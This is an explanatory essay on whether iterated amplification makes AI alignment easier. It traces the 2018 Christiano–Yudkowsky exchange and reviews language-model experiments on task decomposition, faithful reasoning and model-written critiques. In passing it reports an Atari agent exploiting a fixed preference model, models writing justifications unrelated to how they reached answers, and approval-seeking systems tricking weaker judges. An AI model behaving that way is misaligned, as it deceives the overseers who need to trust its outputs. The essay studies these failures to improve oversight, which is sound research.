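# What language-model experiments show about whether amplification makes alignment easier

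## The dispute over amplification and what would test it

Amplification is a way of supervising an AI system on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Developers train today's language models partly by having a person pick the better of two answers, and training makes answers like it more frequent. This depends on the person being able to tell which answer is better. Most people can't judge a plan for a city's transit network or for the security of a large computer network, and a model trained on their verdicts may learn to produce work that only looks good. Amplification gives the person who judges, the *overseer*, help from AI models, which can do parts of the task, look for mistakes in an answer, or argue against each other. If the overseer and models together judge better than the overseer alone, they can supervise a system that the overseer could not.

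The wider aim is *alignment*, building AI systems that act as their users intend. Paul Christiano developed the best-known form of amplification, partly while working at OpenAI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, doubted that it could work. In 2018 they argued in public over whether amplification makes alignment easier or hides the hard part in one of its steps. The sceptical position, called the *difficulty claim* here, is that aligning an amplified system is about as hard as aligning a powerful AI without amplification. Neither could do much to test this at the time. Since about 2022 language models have been good enough to act as the helpers, and researchers have begun to run the experiments.

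### Amplification and distillation, step by step

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the method on five toy problems, one of which shows the whole mechanism. There are 64 numbered boxes, and each holds a slip with a different box's number on it, with no number repeated. A question might ask which box you reach if you start at box 7 and move to the box named on the slip 40 times. The overseer, H, can open a box and read its slip, and knows that 40 steps are 20 steps followed by another 20. H's helper is a model, X, which begins by answering at random.

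Even when X is useless as a helper, H can follow two or three slips by hand. X trains on those answers until it can give them at once. To answer a four-step question, H then asks X which box lies two steps from box 7, hears "19", asks which box lies two steps from box 19, and reports X's answer. This is *amplification*, in which H and X together answer a question that X could not answer alone. X then trains to give the four-step answer directly, with no subquestions. This is *distillation*, in which one fast model learns to reproduce what the slower combination does. Later rounds cover questions of eight to fifteen steps, then sixteen to thirty-one, then up to sixty-three, even though nobody has followed forty slips by hand or shown X a correct forty-step answer.

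With X for the model, the loop that Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, gives in pseudocode comes down to one repeated line:

X ← Distill(Amplify(H, X))

Cotra also lists what must hold for the result to be both aligned and capable. Distillation and amplification must both preserve alignment, and at least some people must be able to raise the system's ability as far as they like by repeating amplification. Yudkowsky disputes all of these conditions.

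On the five toy problems, X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. H had to handle between 6,000 and 24,000 queries, depending on the problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. So the loop can be stable, and learning how to split a problem can take much less supervision than learning to solve it. But H was a short program Christiano and colleagues wrote by hand, for problems whose correct decomposition they already knew. They state that the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

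For real tasks, the method relies on two assumptions, which OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates with network security. A person who cannot defend a whole network must be able to break the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how these might interact. They must also be able to do the smallest pieces, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. Another difference from the boxes is that no formula gives the right weights when H compares two transit designs and has to weigh cost against the needs of different groups of riders. The goal enters the system only through the way H combines the subanswers.

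The comparison with game-playing programs also fails here, because amplification has no outside test like the rules of a game. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, has a similar loop, in which a slow search through possible continuations improves on the moves that a neural network suggests, and the network then trains to imitate the search. Yudkowsky pointed out that such a program stays on target because the rules of Go determine who won.

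Two related proposals from the same year have the same aim. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed *debate*, in which two models take turns making short statements and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed *recursive reward modelling*, in which each model helps the user evaluate the next one's work. For example, a model that summarises plots and checks prose might help someone judge a model that writes novels.

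### The 2018 exchange

Yudkowsky wrote up his objections in March 2018, warning that he might be criticising a straw version of the idea, and published them with Christiano's replies inserted between the paragraphs. In his closing comment, Christiano wrote that he did not understand exactly how hard Yudkowsky expected the problems to be. His impression was that Yudkowsky thought them "just about as hard as solving alignment from scratch", now the best-known phrase from the exchange, but he had no clear sense of why.

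Yudkowsky's own summary is different. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) concludes that the scheme cannot produce an aligned powerful AI "unless you already have an aligned superintelligence", and contrasts this with the milder verdict that the scheme needs some further insights. Christiano's phrase compares two amounts of difficulty, whereas Yudkowsky's summary describes the scheme as circular because it requires the thing it is meant to produce. If the scheme is circular, Christiano's comparison more or less follows. The comparison could also hold without circularity if the missing pieces were very hard.

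Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed less than the quotations suggest. Christiano called the objections legitimate and largely accepted Yudkowsky's account of the problems. He disagreed mainly about the alternatives. He thought other approaches to alignment would run into most of the same problems, so working on them meant putting off the hard part. Yudkowsky said he was still excited by Christiano's thinking and recommended giving him as much money as he could use. Earlier that spring, in *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano (2018) had offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed and had listed possible reasons of his own. One was that some important parts of human thought may be both too big to learn safely from a person and impossible to decompose safely.

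Six objections can be separated in the exchange. Yudkowsky did not number them, and several lean on one another.

### Objection 1: aligned parts need not make an aligned whole

Yudkowsky had pressed Christiano to say what a large amplified system would look like before any distillation. Christiano described people who each live for a single day and pass messages along, none of them understanding the whole. Yudkowsky called this a Chinese Room Bureaucracy, after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who understands no Chinese but produces it fluently by following rules for manipulating symbols. People's good intentions can guide only the work they understand, so if thousands of decent people act as the switches of a computer, their decency doesn't affect what the computer computes.

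Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system made of aligned neurons is aligned. He thought misalignment arises when some process in the system searches hard for things that score well on the wrong measure, which he called problematic optimisation. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them into more capable systems without introducing one, and repeat. When a commenter accused him of deluding himself that he had removed the pressure towards misalignment, Christiano answered that removing it was the goal. He then named several pressures that worried him, including patterns that persist because they spread easily from one member of the system to the next.

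Under that reply, one has to check whether combining the parts sets off a harmful search, rather than what each part is like. It is not obvious that anyone could tell whether it does. A commenter on the prize post, eric_langlois, won $3,000 for arguing that systems general enough to be useful tend to be able to run any program, so a hostile input might make the whole system carry out a computation that no single member would recognise as hostile.

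### Objection 2: small agents may not add up to competence

Hessian-free optimisation is a technique for training neural networks that uses second derivatives, and no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for someone to do engineering with it. Yudkowsky imagined agents who know arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and then stop. He could not see how any number of them would invent such a technique unless they blindly followed the steps of a cleverer program that none of them understood, in which case objection 1 applies in full.

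Christiano replied that the obvious way to convince Yudkowsky would be to run the experiment. Hessian-free optimisation was not a feasible test, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He thought the disagreement was about the *decomposability* of intellectual work, meaning how far people can divide hard thinking into pieces that different workers handle separately. He hoped to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and then to test them. He also accepted that amplification can do no better than a human who thinks for as long as they like, but he thought that limit was high enough.

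In the comments under the post, one reader argued that the size of the pieces matters. The reader found it plausible that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, because ten minutes is too short to absorb what the others have found. This disagreement is about a quantity that can be measured. A commenter who appears to be Christiano forecast good demonstrations within one to two years. When a reader asked for them two years later, the same commenter reported reasonable progress on easier questions but called it "much slower than I had hoped". Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange in his Alignment Newsletter, was most worried by the objection about small pieces and the one about imitation, and expected experiments to settle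 the first.

### Objection 3: a system that trains for approval will hack weaker judges

The collective might become clever by searching for whatever its members approve of. Yudkowsky would by default expect anything much smarter than its judges to find outputs that trick them, because people "are not secure systems". Christiano fully agreed. He said that aligned agents can together carry out an unaligned search, and then "we're back to square one". His scheme works only if the collective can become more capable without such a search, and he thought that this, too, depended on decomposability.

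The distillation step can carry the same danger, depending on the method. In the toy experiments, X learned by copying the amplified overseer's answers. But Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications one would instead train X to maximise a reward based on the overseer's judgments, which makes approval the explicit target. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* makes the general point that when the helper provides the feedback, exploiting the helper is part of the training objective.

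Some evidence of this existed by 2018. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from Atari games in which an agent was trained against a fixed model of human preferences. The agent's score from the preference model kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. They recommend updating the preference model throughout training so that people can correct such loopholes as they appear, but they still call the problem possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. The overseer in that experiment was not amplified, so the result shows that the pressure exists but not whether a stronger overseer would withstand it.

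### Objection 4: X-and-only-X

Yudkowsky described what he called the X-and-only-X problem: training can reward X, which people know how to test for, but they want X without the many harmful side effects that nobody has thought to test for. In his example, a program solves a Rubik's cube and also manipulates the computer's memory chips so that they emit mobile-phone signals. It is easy to confirm that the program solves the cube by running it on some cubes, but much harder to check that it does nothing else.

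Perfect imitation of a person would avoid the problem, and Yudkowsky said this was what drew him to Christiano's thinking in the first place, since a perfect copy has exactly the properties of the original and no extras. Christiano declined the compliment. He thought perfect imitation implausible and was not counting on it. He proposed to solve two further problems instead:

- *Informed oversight*: a smarter agent examines a weaker one, with enough access to the weaker agent's internal workings to tell whether an action has a hidden harmful purpose.
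- *Worst-case reliability*: techniques that find the situations in which a system would behave disastrously, or prove that there are none, or make its internals clear enough for people to see why there are none.

He described both as hard, and as additional to the assumption that amplification works at all. He saw no reason yet for great pessimism about either, but said that proof that one of them was impossible would largely convince him that he was doomed. Amplification contributes to informed oversight by supplying the smarter agent. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the model's own amplified form, a person with access to the model, intermittently inspects the model as it changes during training.

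### Objection 5: imperfect imitation needs a model that somebody already trusts

Yudkowsky argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is harder to build a program whose games a scholar could not tell from those of the Go master Shusaku than to build one that beats him. It follows that a model able to imitate a person in every respect, with no subtle additions, is already a very powerful AI. Amplification therefore either depends on someone having already aligned that AI by other means or starts with a dangerous machine.

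The natural fallback is to accept a rougher imitation from a weaker model. Yudkowsky replied that whether this is safe depends on how the copy differs from the original. A copy of Christiano that is exactly like him but five IQ points duller would probably be safe, but one that merely passes for human in conversation might not be, since it may have any hidden property that a person cannot detect.

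Christiano granted that he could not rely on perfect imitation. He was willing to let the copies make all sorts of mistakes, provided that none of them pursued a harmful aim. Their mistakes would then reduce performance without affecting alignment. To ensure this, he again relied on informed oversight and worst-case reliability. His replies to objections 4 and 5 therefore depend on the same work, which he had not yet done.

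### Objection 6: the cost

Yudkowsky recalled an earlier version in which Christiano would train a million different predictors of human behaviour, compare their predictions, and consult a real person whenever they disagreed, to weed out the unfaithful ones. This would take a million times as much computation, whereas Yudkowsky would have accepted a scheme that ran twenty times slower than its unsafe competitors. It would also need many human samples, each of them a person thinking for a day. Yudkowsky tentatively estimated about 14 million samples for every bad predictor, or about 38,000 years of human thought.

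Christiano was stricter on this point and considered even a tenfold slowdown almost certainly fatal. He had offered the million predictors as one of several possible techniques, but had since grown pessimistic about it and now preferred verification and better insight into models. His best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, one could expose a bad predictor with a small, fixed number of samples.

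Part of the cost has since turned out to be low. According to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, developers can now cheaply reproduce most or all of a model's performance by training a weaker model on its outputs, and copying abilities that came from reinforcement learning costs far less than the original training did. But Yudkowsky's estimate was for making sure that the copy contains nothing besides the original's abilities, and cheap distillation does little to reduce that cost.

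### Removed and relocated difficulty

In most of his replies, Christiano argues that the scheme will work if some other problem is solved. A scheme removes a difficulty if the remaining problem is clearly easier than the original one, and relocates it if the scheme works only once another problem is solved, which may be as hard. Informed oversight is a case of relocation. The toy boxes are a case of removal, because the overseer only has to know how to halve a question and no longer needs to know any forty-step answers.

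A commenter on the 2018 exchange complained that amplification passes "the alignment buck" to the strategy for integrating many small computations into a big one, and added that this problem seemed just as hard as the ordinary alignment problem. The second claim does not follow from the first. If amplification requires solving the integration problem, then carrying it out is at least as hard as solving that problem. But the integration problem might be about as hard as alignment from scratch, or it might be difficult but ordinary engineering, and deciding between these takes a separate argument.

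Yudkowsky did argue for the premise in one place. He asked why, if you could trust a single powerful AI to imitate people faithfully, you wouldn't use the same method to align a powerful AI in the first place. In the prize thread, eric_langlois similarly argued that a distillation procedure that reliably carries a person's values from one model to the next could presumably instil them directly, which would make amplification unnecessary.

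The reply to Yudkowsky, apparently Christiano's, is the best short defence of the scheme in these discussions. Distillation starts with a powerful aligned agent that is too slow and has to produce a faster one, whereas someone starting from scratch has no such agent to supervise the training. The reply concedes that if people could succeed without the stronger overseer, they should skip amplification. So the two sides disagree about how much a stronger overseer helps. If it helps a lot, the relocated problem is easier than the original and Yudkowsky's claim about the difficulty is false, even though every one of Christiano's replies moves the trouble somewhere else. If it helps very little, Yudkowsky is right. The defence also assumes that the overseer is aligned at each round. This is an argument by induction from one model to the next, so it depends on every step preserving alignment.

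### From a comparison to testable parts

No experiment can measure whether one unsolved problem is as hard as another. Nobody has aligned a powerful AI with or without amplification, so the difficulty of both approaches is unknown, and there is no agreed unit for measuring it. The only rough estimate in the exchange is Yudkowsky's guess that difficulties of the X-and-only-X kind would together add about two years to a careful team's project. That guess was for alignment under standard methods, and he gave none for amplification.

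The component objections make testable predictions. If objection 2 is right, a group of workers who each see a small piece of the task should do much worse than one worker with the same total time, and adding workers should not close the gap. If objection 3 is right, training a model against a weaker judge should raise the judge's approval faster than the share of correct answers, and past some point correctness should fall. If objection 4 is right, helpers should fail to bring some flaws to the overseer's notice even when they have every incentive to find them. The computation and hours of human work that amplification requires can be counted directly.

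Objections 1 and 5 are harder to test. Testing objection 1 requires a system that can do things none of its members understands. Objection 5 concerns models capable enough to be dangerous, and an experiment with a harmless model can at most show whether small departures from faithful imitation tend to grow.

A related problem is that experiments usually don't measure worst-case reliability. On the AXRP podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler followed Christiano in dividing alignment into two main parts, giving a good training signal and avoiding catastrophic failures. Amplification mainly addresses the first. An experiment that reports average accuracy can show that the training signal has improved, but it provides almost no evidence about rare catastrophic failures.

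Any such test also needs an overseer who is weaker than the model, or there is nothing to amplify, but someone must know the right answers to score the result. *Sandwiching* is one way to meet both requirements. Non-experts use whatever help the scheme offers to supervise a model that knows more than they do about some subject, and experts who took no part in the supervision then check the outcome. The name refers to the model's knowledge, which lies between that of the two groups. The design works only where such experts exist, whereas Yudkowsky's objections are mostly about systems that no expert could check.

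## Splitting a task into parts

Unlike the 64 boxes, most real tasks have no known way to split them. OpenAI made an early attempt at such a task when it had a language model summarise whole novels.

### Summarising novels from the bottom up

Reading a novel takes many hours, so having people compare summaries of whole novels is a slow way to train a model. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) estimate that this costs more than 50 times as much as their own method, in which the people who supply the training data don't have to read the book.

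A fixed program cuts the novel into chunks short enough for the model, a version of GPT-3 that can take in roughly 1,500 words at a time. The model summarises each chunk in between a fifth and a tenth of its length. The program then joins neighbouring summaries, typically ten to thirteen at a time, and the model summarises the result. This repeats until one summary covers the book. The model also gets its summaries of earlier passages, to give it some sense of the story so far.

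People supervised single steps of this process. Sometimes they wrote a summary for the model to imitate. As training went on, they more often picked the better of two summaries by the model, and Wu and colleagues used those choices to train it further by reinforcement learning. Labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which was a passage of the novel at the lowest level and a series of the model's own summaries at higher levels. Each step was rewarded separately, so a poor summary of the book did not lower the reward for the chapter summaries it was based on.

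Training began with the opening chunks of each book, then added the first step that joins them, and then the whole tree. A model that stopped before the last stage, having trained on only a dozen or so chunks and one joining step per book, summarised whole books about as well as a model that had trained at every level. This is encouraging for amplification, because supervision of small parts carried over to the whole task, which takes more work to supervise.

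Wu and colleagues tested the summaries on the 40 most popular books of 2020, none of which the model had seen. They paid two people to read each book, summarise it, and rate the other summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5, which human summaries sometimes got too. On average, though, the model did much worse than people, and its summaries often read like lists of events. Whole-book summaries also scored well below any of the individual steps, because errors from every lower level carry through to the final summary. More training at the higher levels might have corrected some of this, but Wu and colleagues found it hard to do, and their final full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it.

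The experiment did not include distillation, which here would mean training one model to summarize a whole book directly, so it tests only the amplification half of the loop. Because the task was split up, labellers could give useful feedback without knowing the book. But they had to trust the lower-level summaries, and the quality of those summaries limited the quality of their feedback.

### What a part cannot see

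Splitting a text into passages can remove context that a model needs. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The chapter makes clear that the question is about a dance, but the passage alone does not, and the model wrote that she was asked for "her hand in marriage".

A labeller who sees only the passage has no good reason to mark that summary down. At the next level up, the marriage proposal is part of the text to be summarised. A summary that includes it is faithful to that text, and one that omits it leaves out a major event, so a careful labeller should prefer the summary with the mistake. Every labeller can therefore follow the instructions perfectly and still reward a summary of events that aren't in the book.

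This is a mild case of objection 1, that aligned parts need not make an aligned whole. The labellers could not see enough, but nothing in the tree was searching for a way to mislead anyone, the danger that worried Yudkowsky and Christiano. A limited view matters more when somebody intends harm, because individually harmless requests can add up to a harmful whole.

Showing the model the whole chapter would fix the problem with the dance. Wu and colleagues describe other cases where more context would help less. A clue in a mystery novel may look trivial until the last chapter. Resentment between two characters may build up through details that are each too slight to belong in a chapter summary, so a good summariser leaves them all out, and the next level receives no sign of the resentment. A cleverer split could include a question for every chapter about how the two characters treat each other,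 but someone has to suspect the resentment before they can think of the question. This comes close to objection 2, that small agents may not add up to competence, and it can happen even when each agent is capable.

How badly errors accumulate depends on how the parts combine. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Design and Analysis of LLM-Based Algorithms*, treat a system of model calls as a graph and bound the error of each step's output, y, by a function of the errors in its inputs:

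error(y) ≤ f(error(x₁), …, error(xₖ))

If the system counts something by splitting a text and adding up the counts, f can be the sum of the errors. If it merges sorted lists, f is the largest single error. If it writes several programs and keeps one that passes the tests, f is the smallest. Finer splitting makes each part easier but adds more places for mistakes, so it can raise or lower the total error. If every step in a chain must be right and mistakes are independent, 100 steps that are each right 99% of the time will all be right only about 37% of the time. Mistakes matter much less when f is the smallest error, but that case requires a reliable way to recognise a right answer, which the overseer of a hard task lacks.

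### Splits that people design

Ought, a research organisation that spent several years studying whether people can divide up thinking in this way, also built a tool for answering questions about scientific papers. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) began with the tool's simple two-step program, in which one model picks out the most relevant paragraph and another answers from it. They ran the program on papers for which they already had the answers, traced each wrong answer to the step that caused it, rebuilt that step, and ran the program again.

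On held-out papers, accuracy at describing the placebo in a clinical trial rose from 25% to 65%, though this was measured on only 20 trials. Accuracy at reporting how well participants kept to their treatment rose from 53% to 70%, and accuracy at answering questions about language-processing papers rose from 38% to 69%.

These are large gains, but I would not read them as evidence about splitting up hard reasoning.

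Reppert and colleagues say that their splits mostly help the model use a long text. On the treatment question, the program's most common mistake was to report that a paper gave no information when it did. In all 51 of those cases, it had picked the wrong paragraph.

Reppert and colleagues also tested a simpler question, whether a trial used a placebo at all. They split it into the steps of their own reasoning: list the groups in the trial, describe each one, ask whether any looks like a placebo group, and ask whether participants could have told which group they were in. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%, but these steps added almost nothing. Nearly all the improvement came from another branch of the program, which checked every paragraph for evidence of a placebo and pooled the answers. A keyword search got 94%, although it was very poor at describing the placebo.

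The method also depends on knowing the correct answers, which Reppert and colleagues always had and used to find the runs that had failed. An overseer in amplification doesn't have these answers, and so can't easily tell that a run has failed, let alone at which step. One could tune a split on tasks with known answers, but would still need to know whether it works on tasks without them.

Wen and colleagues (2024) studied a case closer to the overseer's position, in which a model learns to break up solutions to competitive-programming problems in a way that helps non-experts check them. In the placebo program, by contrast, the split is meant to help the model. A split can also make checking harder if it spreads a flaw across the pieces so that each one looks sound.

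### Keeping the parts apart on purpose

The narrow view that led to a dance being mistaken for a marriage proposal can also be useful. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called *chain of thought*, and an overseer might hope to check the reasoning instead of the answer. This only helps if the reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that the written steps actually produced the answer. Models sometimes reach an answer for some other reason and then write a justification for it.

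Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether splitting the question makes this harder. When asked whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model first writes two subquestions asking when each band formed. In the strict version, called factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a fresh context, without seeing the original question or the other subquestions. It then receives the subanswers and gives a final answer. In a looser version, it writes the subquestions and their answers in a single response.

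They compared both versions with ordinary chain of thought on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. They measured faithfulness in several ways. In one test, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed, as it should if the model relies on what it has written. In another, the user said they thought a wrong answer was correct.

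| Method | Correct answers | Answers that change after a planted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Answering each subquestion in a separate context reduces the influence of a user's wrong suggestion because a prompt such as "When was the band The Shins formed?" contains nothing about the final answer the user believes. Some influence remains, presumably because the steps that write the subquestions and combine the answers still have the suggestion in their context. Answering the subquestions in one shared context did worse on this test than ordinary chain of thought, so the protection seems to come from separating the contexts and not from the question-and-answer format.

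The strict version scored about four points lower than chain of thought, but it still beat the 79.7% that the model scored when it was given worked examples and answered without reasoning. Some of the loss occurred because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, then repeated them without fixing them.

The planted-mistake result has mixed implications for oversight, because an answer that depends more on the written steps is easier to check through those steps but also more exposed to a wrong one. Radhakrishnan and colleagues show that the written reasoning has more influence on the answer, which is a precondition for supervising a model by its reasoning. But no overseer took part in the experiment, so it did not test whether a person reading the reasoning would catch more mistakes. The researchers also caution that nobody has ground truth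 for a model's real reasoning, and that they tested only one model.

### Wentworth's case against factorisation

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that experiments like these were hardly necessary, because people could already see the answer in everyday working life. He called his argument a deliberately uncharitable rant that conveyed his intuitions, not his considered view, but it is still the best-known criticism of *problem factorisation*, his name for splitting tasks in this way.

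His main evidence was ordinary companies. He thought anyone who has worked at one with more than a dozen people knows that people are bad at dividing up intellectual work. He argued that bureaucracies perform badly even though most officials are decent people trying to help, because coordination is scarce and difficult. He granted that some problems divide well, as assembly lines show. But he pointed out that a plan for alignment that relies on factorisation must divide every subproblem, and a single one that can't be divided could be enough to make the plan fail. He also complained that the papers with decent results had picked tasks that were easy to split and had fixed the split in advance. Wu and colleagues did fix the split in advance, but they chose fiction because they thought it the hardest kind of book to summarise.

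Wentworth also pointed to an experiment that Ought ran in late 2018. Programmers worked in relay on mathematical puzzles that would take one programmer 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each had ten minutes with the problem, the code and a shared document of notes before handing over to someone new. The 103 volunteers solved four of the 40 problems. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document and spending all ten minutes reading it. The longest relay involved 41 people and ended with a one-line bug that none of them had had time to find. A participant told Wentworth that when a relay succeeded, it was often because one person ignored the notes and solved the whole problem.

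The relay is weaker evidence than it looks. The volunteers worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so many problems got no more time than a single programmer might have needed. Ought described the experiment as exploratory and concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than one person. The relay also wasn't much like amplification, in which workers get self-contained subquestions rather than a half-finished document. The same participant made the most progress when the previous player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the larger problem.

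Ought later built software for splitting a task into a tree of smaller tasks, and tried having people evaluate arguments piece by piece. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) reported the results. Wei Dai, a frequent participant in these debates, commented that they did not seem very conclusive.

Dai also questioned the comparison with companies, because economists mostly attribute organisations' inefficiency to their members' different interests, and copies of one well-meaning model would not have different interests. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who all wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating, because finding out who knows what, and whose work helped, is hard even among friends. He added that even without bad intentions, workers will tend to pass on an urgent and persuasive message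 from deep in the tree whether or not it is true, and a very large tree will produce many such messages. Christiano had listed much the same worry in 2018.

Rohin Shah replied that he had predicted the relay's failure. For one of the harder puzzles, he had expected ten-minute shifts to take more than 50 times as long as a person working alone, but he said he would have been much more hopeful about 30-minute shifts. He also thought AI systems have an advantage over companies because one model fills every role. Developers can work out an elaborate way of dividing the work once and use it everywhere, whereas a company has to teach it to each employee. Wentworth accepted this point and said that if so much depends on it, people should be testing it.

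Shah's reply seems right as far as it goes, and it makes the dispute a matter of degree. If splitting a task into ten-minute pieces really slows the work by a factor of 50, and 30-minute pieces slow it much less, then the useful size depends on how large a piece a trusted overseer can handle. A 50-fold slowdown would be a serious problem for Christiano, who thought a tenfold one almost certainly fatal, though distillation would confine much of the slowdown to training.

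### Models that split their own tasks

Wentworth's complaint about fixed splits is now out of date. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model determine how its input is split. They store the text as a variable in a programming environment and at first show the model little more than the text's length and opening words. The model then writes code that searches the text, cuts it up, and calls a language model on any number of the pieces. Those calls can make further calls.

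In one of their tests, GPT-5 had to answer questions about a collection of 1,000 documents, which is far too long for it to read at once. It scored zero alone, 88.0% with the programming environment but no calls to other models, and 91.3% with one level of calls. So most of that gain came from being able to search the text, not from delegation. Delegation mattered more on a test that requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a list. The list fits in GPT-5's context, but GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. The environment without calls raised this to 43.9, one level of calls to 58.0, and three levels to 76.0. But on questions about computer code, a third level of calls brought the score back down from 66 to 58.

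Apart from the cost of each run, these results all measure capability. They bear on objection 2, since many calls that each saw a small piece did what one model seeing everything could not, although comparing pairs is by design a task that can be split into parts. They have almost no bearing on whether amplification keeps a system aligned. In amplification, the trusted, weaker party directs stronger helpers. Here GPT-5 delegated to GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, and the experimenters scored the answers against ground truth.

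A model can also be good at each part of a task but bad at combining them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on operations such as inserting a number into a list. Models that practised single operations got better at those but improved little, if at all, on long sequences of them. Models that practised sequences improved at both. On a task where the results of separate branches of work must be combined, the models that had practised single operations did the individual parts almost perfectly, but their accuracy on the whole task soon fell to nearly zero as the problems grew longer.

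This need not conflict with the book experiment, where training on the openings was enough for the model to summarise whole novels. Those openings included a joining step, and summarising a string of summaries is much like summarising a passage. When joining the parts takes a different skill from doing them, the overseer has to supervise the joining too, and must be able to see how the parts fit together.

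## Models that criticise answers for a human checker

A second model, the *critic*, can help the overseer judge an answer without splitting up the task. It reads the whole answer and points out flaws, so the overseer only has to check those. This helps if checking a stated flaw is much easier than finding it, as it usually is with a bad step in a long proof, and if the critic mentions the flaws that matter.

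### Finding flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested model-written critiques of summaries covering particular aspects of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, the answer described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game.

Paid labellers wrote summaries, criticised model-written summaries, and marked which model-written critiques were helpful. Each model learned to imitate all of this work, so one model wrote both the summaries and the critiques. Saunders and colleagues therefore expected the critic to have any information about mistakes that the summariser had.

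In the main experiment, labellers listed as many flaws in a summary as they could find. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques written by the model and could adopt any of them with a click. The labellers with critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. Labellers working alone found flaws in 54% of the model's summaries and gave them an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while those with critiques found flaws in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9.

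Labellers can list more flaws without judging answers better. They edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted, and a plausible complaint about a good summary can look just like a sound complaint about a bad one. To check for this, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a serious but hard-to-spot flaw. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted labellers' complaints to be valid, against 73% without assistance, so the critiques don't seem to have made labellers much more gullible.

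Even with help, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws in texts of under 3,000 words. The task was fairly easy, taking people about ten minutes at most, and Saunders and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to harder tasks. In an earlier version of the experiment, labellers compared two summaries, which is closer to how people usually supply training data. Critiques written by people made those comparisons more accurate, but the improvement from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from noise.

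Critiques must also improve as models do, because better models make subtler mistakes. Labellers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries but in over 30% of the strongest models'. Even so, larger models were more likely to write a helpful critique of their own flawed work. Amplification needs this trend, but the evidence comes from only five models, and the results on artificial tasks such as addition were less clear. Saunders and colleagues don't know whether the trend would hold if they trained both the writer and the critic with reinforcement learning. Labellers also had to judge which critiques were helpful, so the measure misses flaws that neither they nor the model noticed.

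### Detecting a flaw and putting it into words

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to explain why to a person. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compared a model's ability to produce an answer, to tell good answers from bad, and to put the flaw in an answer into words. They put all three abilities on one scale by having the model write two answers to each question, choosing between them in different ways, and measuring how good the chosen answer was.

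Suppose a model gives two answers to each question, and each answer has an independent 60% chance of being right. Out of 100 questions, both answers will be right on about 36, both wrong on about 16, and exactly one right on about 48. The choice between the two answers matters only on those 48.

- Choosing at random finds the right answer on half of the 48, giving 36 + 24 = 60 right answers. This is the model's score for producing answers.
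- The model can also rate each answer for flaws. If the better-rated answer is right on 36 of the 48, choosing by rating gives 36 + 36 = 72.
- Finally, the model can write a critique of each answer. A person checks both critiques and rejects the answer with the more serious valid flaw. If this finds the right answer on 30 of the 48, it gives 36 + 30 = 66.

Choosing answers with the help of the model's critiques has gained six questions over choosing at random, and choosing by the model's own ratings would have gained another six. That second gain is a rough measure of what the model can detect but its critiques don't convey to the person.

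In the experiment with summaries, choosing by the model's ratings worked better than choosing by critique, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. Showing the person eight critiques per summary instead of one narrowed the gap but did not seem to close it. On tasks with known answers, the model's ratings did better on a logic puzzle, while critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. Critiques have a small built-in advantage, because the model can raise a complaint it isn't sure of and the person will discard it if it is wrong.

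Saunders and colleagues also tried replacing the person with a model that scored how helpful each critique was. They tested this method on the pairs of honest and misleading summaries, where they knew which summary it should choose. The method did worse than the model's direct rating of the summaries, however many critiques they sampled.

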